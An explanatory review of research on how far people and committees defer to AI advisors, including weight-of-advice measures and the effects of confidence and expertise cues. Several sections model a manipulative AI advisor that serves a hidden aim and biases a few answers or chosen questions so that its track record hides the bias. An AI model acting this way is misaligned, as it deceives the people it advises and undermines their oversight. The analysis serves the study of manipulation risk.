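# How much human teams defer to AI advisors, and what that means for manipulation risk

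## What deference to an advisor means and how it is measured

An advisor is a person or an AI system that offers a judgement to the people making a decision. Deference is the degree to which those people let the advisor's judgement replace their own. Psychologists have measured it for about thirty years, mostly with human advisors, and AI researchers have adopted their methods. These measurements matter for safety because an AI advisor could serve an aim that the group it advises does not know about. Its influence would then depend on how much weight the members give its advice and how they combine their views.

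A committee of three must decide what share of a city's road budget goes to maintenance. Before hearing any advice, the members favor 30, 40 and 50 percent. An AI recommends 60. The members reconsider, write down 42, 48 and 54, and settle on the average, 48. Without the AI, they would have settled on 40. We would need to know how good the AI's advice was to judge whether this eight-point shift is large, and why it recommended 60 to judge whether the shift is worrying.

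### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure deference is the judge-advisor experiment, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. A participant, whom researchers call the judge, first answers a question alone. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final answer, which can be the judge's first answer, the advisor's or a different one.

In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) had 83 German students complete 72 rounds of an advice-taking task. The students played meteorologists who estimated the yearly rainfall of Asian cities from a few imperfect station readings, and sometimes from none. After making all their first estimates, they went through the cities again and saw a colleague's estimate, and how many readings the colleague had, before giving their final answers. They knew the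 colleague was a computer simulation of an average participant. Accurate final estimates earned a bonus of up to three euros.

The usual score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The committee's middle member started at 40, received advice of 60 and ended at 48. This member moved 8 of the possible 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.4. The other two members moved 12 of 30 points and 4 of 10, so their weights are also 0.4. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway to it, and 1 means the judge adopted it.

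When the first answer already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined; Schultze and Chen had to drop 4 of some 6,000 answers for this reason. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that such cases are rare, perhaps fewer than 5 percent. Researchers commonly reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This does little harm unless the advice is worthless. The true weight is then near 0, random variation puts some scores above it and some below, and resetting only the negative ones makes judges look more deferential than they were. Schultze and Chen avoided this by setting the lower limit at −1 instead of 0.

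A small gap between the judge's first answer and the advice can also distort the ratio. For example, a judge who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 scores 3. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes replacing the ratio with regression, which estimates the influence of the first answer and of the advice across many judgements at once.

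One meta-analysis put the mean weight at 0.39, a sign of egocentric discounting (giving one's own judgement more weight than its accuracy warrants). But Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that people's weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, so people do not consistently move 39 percent of the way towards the advice. This difference can change a committee's decision. Suppose a committee uses its middle estimate, and the member at 50 adopts the AI's 60 while the other two do not move. The average weight is one third, but the decision stays at 40. If all three members had moved a third of the way, the decision would have been about 47.

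Advice can also affect people when its measured weight is 0. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) asked 27 students to estimate distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that differed from their estimates by 5 to 75 percent. When the advice was closest, the students kept their first estimate about 80 percent of the time but became more confident in it, an effect the formula doesn't measure.

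Most of this evidence concerns people deciding alone. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies. In the typical laboratory experiment among them, a participant works alone, receives an unsolicited opinion from an anonymous peer, and decides within minutes. Members of a committee can watch one another react to the advice, so the weight given to advice, when measured in individuals, may not apply to committees.

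### Choices between options

Many decisions have no midpoint. A committee that must pick one of two contractors can't move 40 percent of the way towards the AI's choice. For these decisions, the measure of deference is how often people adopt the advisor's option when it differs from their own, called the following rate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance on an AI as the corresponding probability.

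The following rate counts only the choices where the AI disagreed with the member's first choice. If a member makes 100 choices, the AI agrees with the first choice in 70 of them, and the member switches to the AI's choice in 12 of the other 30, the following rate is 12 out of 30, or 0.4. The member's final choice matches the AI's 82 times out of 100, but that figure overstates deference because it includes the 70 choices where they already agreed.

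Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found both figures in use across 22 experiments on AI advice, under the names "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction". They also warn against using trust questionnaires in place of either figure. A person may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust a system because it tends to agree with them.

For experiments that never record a first choice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the rate by comparing people who had no AI with people who did. If 60 percent of the first group choose differently from the AI, and only 45 percent of the second group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a rate of 0.25. Because this estimate compares groups, it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

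### How much weight is too much

Suppose that the judge's errors and the advisor's errors each average out to zero, and that neither has anything to do with the other. Call the average squared error of each their error variance. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the final answer has an error variance of

(1 − w)² × judge's variance + w² × advisor's variance

which is smallest when

w = judge's variance / (judge's variance + advisor's variance)

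The best weight to put on the advice is one half when the judge and advisor are equally accurate, and three quarters when the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's. Adopting the advice completely is best only when the judge knows nothing or the advisor never errs, but even a rather poor advisor's advice should get a little weight.

Schultze and Chen designed the rainfall task so that the best weight for the colleague's advice was known for every city. It was one half when the student and the colleague had the same number of readings, and two thirds when the colleague had twice as many. With equal readings, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.44, less than the best weight. Undue deference is the opposite error of giving advice more weight than its accuracy and honesty warrant.

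The benchmark changes when several people hear the same advice. Suppose the three committee members and the AI are all equally accurate, with independent errors. A member deciding alone should give the AI a weight of one half. If all three do so and the committee averages their answers, the AI gets half the total weight and each member a sixth. The error variance of the decision is then a third of one person's, the same as if the three had averaged their own estimates without the AI. The AI's weight should be a quarter, which lowers the variance to a quarter of one person's. So each member can defer by the right amount for an individual while the committee defers too much. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe the reverse case, in which one person hears the average of four independent advisors and should give it a weight of 0.8.

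Independence is a strong assumption. If the AI and the members all worked from the same inflated repair estimates, the average of their figures would be inflated too.

Researchers disagree more about the benchmark for choices between options. Studies often count accepting any advice that turns out to be wrong as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that this leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet researchers often attribute most of its losses to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the advice with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information and knowledge of how reliable the person and the AI are. They then divide the person's losses into those from following the advice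 too often or too rarely and those from following it in the wrong cases, which can be large even when the person follows it at the ideal rate.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

The advisor errors discussed so far are accidental and fall on both sides of the truth. A manipulative advisor shapes its advice to serve an aim it hides from the people it advises, so its errors lean in one direction and occur where they help it achieve that aim.

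An advisor can push for a result without manipulating anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and uses facts and evidence the listener can examine and reject. It describes manipulation as influence that bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Other definitions put more emphasis on concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes it as covertly pursuing a goal that users never agreed to and would not think to look for.

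The two emphases do not always coincide. The committee's AI might give only true facts, but select them because they favour a road contractor whose interest the committee knows nothing about. That hidden aim is enough to make the AI a manipulative advisor in the sense defined above. If the AI had disclosed at the start that it was working for the contractor, presenting the same facts would have been open persuasion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar example. An AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk is helping them, but the same prompt may be manipulation if it is sent mainly to meet an insurer's compliance rule. The wording of advice is therefore often not enough to determine whether it is manipulative.

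Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even when it fails. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The outcome to measure for a group is the group shift, which is the difference between what the group decides with a manipulative advisor and what it would have decided with an honest one. Honest advice would also have moved the committee, so only part of its move from 40 to 48 counts as group shift. Suppose an honest AI would have recommended 45. If the members had again moved 0.4 of the way toward the advice, they would have written 36, 42 and 48, and settled on 42. The group shift is therefore 48 minus 42, or 6 points. An experiment that compared manipulative advice with no advice would give 8 points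 instead.

A good track record gives limited protection against occasional manipulation. Suppose a committee member's typical error (the square root of the error variance) is 10 points and the AI's is 5. The best weight on the AI's answer is then 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the AI adds 15 points to its answer on five questions in every hundred and answers the rest honestly, its average squared error rises from 25 to about 36. Its typical error rises from 5 points to 6, still well below the member's 10, and the best single weight across all questions drops only to 0.73. A member who applies that weight to an altered answer ends up 11 points higher than if the advice had been honest. If the member knew which answers were altered, but not in which direction, the best weight on those answers would be 0.29.

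An honest advisor that is slightly less precise on every question, with a typical error of 6 points, would have the same average record, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two. The 95 honest answers lead people to give weight to the other five. The average also counts every question equally, whereas an advisor that serves a contractor can limit its bias to the largest contracts. To find that bias, someone would have to at least suspect who the contractor is and score the AI separately on the questions where that contractor stands to gain.

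## How much weight one person gives to advice from an AI

Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than advice, makes people less accurate when the advice is good, but it also limits how far a dishonest advisor can sway them. If people give an AI's advice more weight than a person's, a dishonest AI can sway them further than a dishonest person can.

### The baseline from human advice

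The mean weight of 0.39 mentioned earlier comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022). They combined 346 measurements from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. The advisors were mostly human, but the definition of advice also allowed for algorithms. Bailey and colleagues left out decisions by pairs and groups, so the figure describes people deciding alone.

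People's beliefs about the advisor mattered most. The mean weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Some descriptions simply called the advisor a novice or an expert. People's age and gender, and how individualistic their country's culture was, made no detectable difference.

These figures may be slightly high, because studies that find little advice-taking may be less likely to be published. When Bailey and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the three means fell to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. They also conclude that only the perceived accuracy of the advice, not its actual accuracy, had an effect of its own. Their analysis can't settle this, because they could establish actual accuracy for only 35 percent of the measurements and so left it out of the model that compared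 the predictors.

People can discount advice and still defer to it too much. A weight of 0.32 is best when the advisor's error variance is about twice the judge's, and less accurate advice should get less weight. By contrast, an expert whose error variance is a third of the judge's should get a weight of 0.75, well above the 0.48 people gave to advisors they thought were good.

When people had no information about the advisor's quality, the weight they gave to advice also depended on the type of question. It was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 for forecasts and matters of opinion. The question of how much of a road budget should go to maintenance is closer to the second type.

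### Why people discount advice

One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people anchor on their own answer and adjust it too little. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, point to two problems with this explanation. People still discount advice they receive before they see the question, when they have no first answer to adjust. They also often ignore advice completely or adopt it completely, which doesn't look like adjusting too little.

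Another explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's, so their own seems better supported. But people also discount advice about unfamiliar situations, where they have few reasons of their own.

Wang and Du propose that people discount advice because they are confident in their own answer and have little trust in the advice. In their first experiment, 50 people estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass, saw an estimate from an adviser they knew nothing about, and estimated again. They gave the advice a mean weight of 0.24. More confident people gave it less weight and more trusting people gave it more, and the two ratings together accounted for about half of the variation in weight.

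Wang and Du then changed confidence and trust separately. Blurring the photographs made people less confident, and they gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for clear photographs. When the researchers described the adviser as a trained expert, the weight was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for an untrained novice. But the expert's estimates were also more accurate, so the description wasn't the only difference. Participants rated their trust after giving their final answers, and having followed the advice may have raised their ratings.

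These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If anchoring were the only cause, people would give an AI's advice the same weight as a person's. If the cause is that people don't know the advisor's reasons, an AI that explains its answers should get more weight than one that only gives a number. If the cause is confidence and trust, the weight depends on what people currently believe about AI.

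### Whether an AI's advice gets more weight

Researchers long assumed that people distrust algorithms. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl found that statistical formulas predicted better than clinical experts, and the experts were sceptical. Later experiments found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake were less willing to use it, and other researchers often cited this as evidence of a general "algorithm aversion".

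*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to the same advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the figure came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. Experiments on the popularity of songs and on romantic attraction had similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

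Even then, the effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professional forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made the forecasters' answers less accurate.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports a similar comparison with a language model. In Osaka, 87 students read 30 news articles, some of which an older model had written in whole or in part, and estimated what share of each article was human-written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.59 and their peers' estimates 0.33.

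ChatGPT was hardly more accurate than the students. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, its advice averaged 0.721, the peers' advice 0.719 and the students' own first answers about 0.71. If the students' errors were independent of their advisors' errors, the best weight for either advisor would have been close to one half, so the students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and their peers much too little. ChatGPT gave only a number, without reasons, so the students can't have given it more weight because of how it explained its answers.

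Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions in 2025 with 133 new students. These students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.51, lower than in the first sessions. They gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, even though the linguists' estimates were less accurate than ChatGPT's (0.692 against 0.722). Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI had changed between the two sets of sessions. But they had also moved the questionnaire about those beliefs to before the task, and different students took part, so the decline could have other causes.

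| Experiment | Question | Weight of AI or algorithm | Weight of human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 (other participants) |
| Logg and colleagues | A song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 (other participants) |
| Logg and colleagues | Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 (other participants) |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 | Human-written share of an article | 0.59 | 0.33 (peers) |
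| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | Human-written share of an article | 0.51 | 0.32 (peers), 0.55 (linguists) |

Some professionals also give algorithms a lot of weight. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients, before and after seeing the estimate of an established risk calculator. The mean weight they gave the calculator was 0.54, but the weight varied widely between cases. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29 percent of cases and adopted its figure exactly in 27 percent. They ended up near the midpoint between their first estimate and the calculator's in only 12 percent. Half of the doctors had read how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, which made no detectable difference to how far they moved toward its estimate.

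### Stated preference and behaviour

Much of the research on attitudes to AI asks people what they think of an AI's decisions but doesn't measure whether they would act on them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined both kinds of measurement, 442 in total, from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. For example, MIT Sloan describes people as reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, even though it does at least as well as doctors, because they want a diagnosis tailored to them.

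Individual studies vary widely around these averages. In the situations most favourable to AI, about four in five new studies would find a result between a slight preference for humans (0.14) and a strong preference for AI (0.67), according to the supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?*. The supplement lists no articles published after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the averages may not hold for today's chatbots.

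The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found a similar gap. People who only evaluated advice rated AI and human advice about equally, but people who had to decide whether to accept it preferred human advice. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

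The Osaka students, by contrast, acted on ChatGPT's advice more than on their peers'. This may be because the task was impersonal and the other students had no special skill at it. A road budget is impersonal too, so committee members may behave more like these students than like patients choosing a treatment.

A person's attitude to AI helps predict how much they will defer to it. In Osaka, students who believed AI was better at the task gave its advice more weight, but students who used ChatGPT more often did not. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time and so no better than guessing. Among participants who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the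 faces apart. Among those who thought it came from people, greater trust in humans was not associated with worse performance.

### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

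In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

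People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the advice, so the 79.8 percent doesn't show how often people followed it. Many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. Comparing people with and without the chatbot, as *Beyond AI advice* does, shows its influence better. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points from 45.8 percent, which means it changed about 31 percent of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. A right chatbot corrected about 46 percent of the answers that they would otherwise have got wrong. These shares include people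 who never opened the chat. If those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the shares among them were about 59 and 85 percent.

This deference may have been reasonable, because GPT-4o could normally solve most puzzles of this kind and participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had made it fail. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with the odds about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in trust.

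A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit did (72 and 75 percent).

In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

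| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its right answers after consulting it | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected wrong answers about twice as often and right answers less often. They also became much better at solving puzzles alone, but wrong advice from the chatbot still reduced their correct answers by about the same proportion. Accuracy fell by 28 percent without rewards and feedback (from 42.4 to 30.7 percent) and by 29 percent with them (from 64.2 to 45.5 percent). People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they tried harder and solved more of the puzzles themselves. This comparison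 is rough because the figures for accuracy without the chatbot rest on a single puzzle per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback.

According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their evidence comes from seven trick puzzles, which are a narrow basis for such a general claim.

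### Advice far from one's own answer

Several studies have found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own answer. This could mean that they reject distant advice, or only that they don't move in full proportion to the distance. Suppose a committee member moves 5 points toward advice that is 10 points away, which is a weight of 0.5. If the member moves 12 points toward advice that is 40 points away, the weight falls to 0.3, even though the member has moved more than twice as far. If the member moves only 2 points, they have largely rejected the advice.

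Social judgement theory, a theory of attitude change, predicts that people will reject advice that is far from their own opinion. Schultze and colleagues proposed instead that people shift their opinion more as the advice gets further from it, but by less for each additional point of distance.

The British doctors fit the alternative better. When the calculator's estimate was close to their own, each additional point of distance moved them by about 0.78 points. On the curve fitted by Pálfi and colleagues, this falls to about 0.58 points at a distance of 50. The doctors' total movement would start to shrink only at a distance of nearly 200 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier study, experienced doctors claimed to ignore such a calculator when it contradicted them.

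Advice very close to a person's own answer can also get little weight, because the person sees no need to change it. Fu and Hanaki found that a larger gap made students more likely to use the advice, but reduced how far they moved when they did. The average weight could therefore be highest at a middle distance. However, Wang and Du found no effect of distance in the two experiments where they tested for it.

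If people react as the doctors did, an advisor with a hidden aim can move them further with exaggerated advice than with moderate advice, even though they give the exaggerated advice less weight. But the doctors were using an honest, well-tested calculator, and might have reacted differently to extreme advice from a source they suspected.

### Discounting as a defence

Discounting looks like a mistake if the advisor is honest and as accurate as the judge. It can be sensible if the judge is unsure of that. Suppose an advisor adds a hidden bias of b points to every answer, on top of its random errors. The random errors average out to zero but the bias doesn't, so the advisor's average squared error is its error variance plus b². The best weight becomes

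w = judge's variance / (judge's variance + advisor's variance + b²)

In the earlier example, where the judge's typical error was 10 points and the AI's was 5, the best weight on the AI's advice was 0.80. If the advice also has a bias of 10 points, the best weight falls to 100 / (100 + 25 + 100), or 0.44. A bias of 5 points gives 0.67, and one of 20 points gives 0.19. These figures assume that the judge knows the size of the bias but not its direction, since a judge who knew both could subtract the bias from the advice.

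The formula can also be used to calculate how much hidden bias a judge would have to suspect for ordinary discounting to be justified. If judge and advisor are both typically off by 10 points, the average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found is best when the advisor has a hidden bias of about 7.5 points.

This defence reduces accuracy when the advisor is honest. The table shows the typical error of the final answer for the judge and AI in the example:

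| | Weight of 0.80 | Weight of 0.44 | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 4.5 | 6.0 | 10 |
| AI with a hidden bias of 10 points | 9.2 | 7.5 | 10 |

Even the biased AI makes the judge more accurate than no advice would, so a judge could be satisfied with it while it pushes every answer in its preferred direction. A 10-point bias shifts each answer by 8 points at a weight of 0.80 and by 4.4 points at a weight of 0.44.

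Jaquiery used simulations in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* to test whether discounting advice could have evolved as a defence against misleading advice. Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, which each made 60 estimates and advised one another. Agents with more accurate final answers were more likely to reproduce and pass on the weight they gave to advice. When all the advice was honest, the best weight was 0.5. When 0.6 to 0.9 percent of it was badly misleading, the average weight fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 over 100 generations, similar to what many experiments with people find. At those rates, most agents never received a misleading answer.

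The size of this effect is hard to reconcile with the formula. As Jaquiery describes the simulation, a misleading answer was typically no more than about four times as far from the truth as an honest one. If 0.9 percent of answers were misleading, the average squared error of advice would rise by about an eighth, and the best weight would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47. The simulations also scored agents on absolute error, which penalises rare large errors less than squared error does. On these figures, occasional deception justifies some discounting, but not a weight as low as 0.2 or 0.3.

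Jaquiery found that discounting also evolved without deception, when advice was less precise than the agents' own estimates or when agents expressed confidence on different scales. Discounting therefore doesn't show that people are on guard against manipulation.

People can also adjust how much weight they give a particular advisor. Pálfi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in which participants received either good or poor advice and learned the correct answer after each question. They gave the good advice a weight of 0.52 and the poor advice 0.26. This learning depends on finding out the correct answers. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback, and those who faced more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

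When people can't check the answers, a large gap between the advice and their own answer can be a sign of manipulation. In the earlier example, an AI adds 15 points on five questions in every hundred. If errors follow a bell curve, an AI answer 10 points above the judge's has about a 7 percent chance of being one of the altered answers, and one 30 points above has about a 44 percent chance. A judge who suspected this kind of manipulation would be right to give distant advice less weight. If the judge were sure the AI was honest, the best weight would be the same at every distance.

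The less people discount an advisor's advice, the more its bias can shift their answers. At the weights Fu and Hanaki measured in 2023 and 2024, a 10-point bias in a peer's advice would move a student's answer by 3.3 points, and the same bias in ChatGPT's advice would move it by 5.9.

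## How stated confidence, signs of expertise and agreement among advisors change that weight

People rarely know how accurate an advisor is on a given question. They judge by how sure the advisor sounds, what they have heard about its competence, and whether other advisors agree with it. All three cues can be informative, but a wrong or dishonest advisor can often produce them too. Nearly all the experiments in this section tested people deciding alone, with advice from an AI or a simulated advisor.

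### Stated confidence

A confidence cue is a sign in the advice of how sure the advisor is, such as a percentage or assertive wording. People tend to take certainty as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is reasonable with human advisors, because someone who knows the answer usually feels surer than someone who is guessing, and someone who is often sure but wrong loses credibility.

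Suppose the committee's AI is typically off by 5 points when it sounds sure and by 15 when it sounds unsure, and that it sounds sure half the time. A member who is typically off by 10 points should give the sure-sounding answers a weight of 0.80 and the unsure ones 0.31. Now suppose the AI makes the same errors but sounds sure at random. Its average squared error is 125 whether it sounds sure or not, so the best weight is always 0.44. A member who still gives the sure-sounding answers a weight of 0.80 defers to them far too much.

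The value of a confidence cue therefore depends on how closely an advisor's confidence follows its accuracy, which is separate from how accurate the advisor is overall. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separated the two by using four advisors that were each confident on half of their answers. One was right on all of its confident answers but only 20 percent of the others, or 60 percent overall. Another was right 80 percent of the time, whether confident or not. A confident answer from the first advisor is safer to follow than one from the second, even though the first is less accurate overall.

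In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make such distinctions. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged its main direction and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. They then saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. After every round, they learned the true direction. An answer within 10 degrees of it counted as accurate.

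Each participant worked with seven advisors in turn, for 54 rounds each. The researchers built the advisors from the participant's own results. One advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and one was 20 points less accurate. Two others were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. In the next pair, one advisor's confidence strongly predicted its accuracy, and the other's did not predict it at all. The seventh matched the participant in every respect.

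In the first experiment, with 46 of the participants, the mean weight of advice was 0.36. It should have been about 0.5, since the advisors were on average as accurate as the participants. Zonca and colleagues also built a statistical model that calculated the best final answer in each round from the same information the participants had. The table uses their estimates to show how much weight an advisor gained from a 20-point advantage over the participant.

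| Advisor's 20-point advantage | Weight people added | Weight the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Average confidence | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Confidence in this answer, compared with each one's average | 0.10 | 0.14 |

An advisor that was simply more confident on average gained as much weight as one that was more accurate by the same number of points. Participants partly corrected for an advisor's habitual overconfidence, but much less than the model did.

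They also made too little use of changes in an advisor's confidence from one answer to the next, which were often informative, though they used changes in their own confidence almost as well as the model did. Their own confidence was not an especially good guide, since they rated their chance of being right at 69 percent on average but were right 46 percent of the time.

Participants also did not reliably notice which advisor's confidence was informative. After 54 rounds with feedback, their ratings of the two advisors that differed in this respect were not significantly different. However, they wrongly thought the advisor with informative confidence was more accurate than they were.

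### How much a language model's confidence reveals

A language model can word a guess as firmly as a fact, so its answers are a better sign of knowledge if it declines to answer when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In its late 2026 tests, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed instead of declining.

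How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer strongly affects how reliable its answers are. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40 and declines the rest, so 75 percent of its 80 answers are right. The second guesses wrongly on only 2, so 97 percent of its 62 answers are right. A user who sees a single answer can't tell which kind of model wrote it. The test covers factual questions, and a model that admits ignorance of facts might still be too sure of a forecast or a recommendation.

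Asking the model how sure it is helps only if its stated confidence follows the evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared language models' confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. The models' confidence was too high in answers they had already given, and fell too far when they received advice against those answers. If such a model backs down when a committee member challenges it, that is weaker evidence against its answer than it may seem. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

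The words an AI uses to express confidence affect how much people rely on it, as do the percentages it gives. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely too much on an AI.

### The user's own confidence

How far people defer also depends on their confidence in themselves and in the AI, and the advice can change both. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. For each event, participants could request a plan that ChatGPT had written in advance. The researchers had removed an important step from each plan and warned participants in the instructions that such systems can make mistakes.

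Participants requested the AI's plan for 81 percent of the events. They were more likely to request it when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. When they requested it, more than half of the plans they submitted scored at least 80 percent for text similarity to the AI's.

Plans written with the advice were fuller but seem to have been checked less carefully. They covered 55 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 percent for plans written without advice. But only 15 percent of them included the missing step, compared with 30 percent of the others. People who requested advice may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much effort they wanted to make, so this comparison doesn't prove that the advice caused the omissions.

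In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people received advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Participants in these studies didn't learn how good their plans were, so the added confidence can't have come from seeing the advice succeed. If confidence in the AI also leads people to ask for more advice, as the first study suggests, their reliance could grow without any evidence that the advice is good.

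### Signs of expertise

An expertise signal is a label, track record or description that suggests an advisor is competent, and it is the cue with the best-documented effect. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people gave advisors described as good a mean weight of 0.48, compared with 0.32 for those described as poor. These descriptions are too vague to establish how much more weight an expert should get, but experiments that give people more precise information can show whether they adjust enough.

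Before the other 43 participants worked with each advisor, Zonca and colleagues showed them precise information: their own accuracy and the advisor's, the average confidence of both, and a graph of how well each one's confidence predicted accuracy. These participants still gave advice a mean weight of only 0.35. Overall, their use of advice was not significantly closer to the model's than in the first experiment, though they responded somewhat better when the advisor was more confident than they were.

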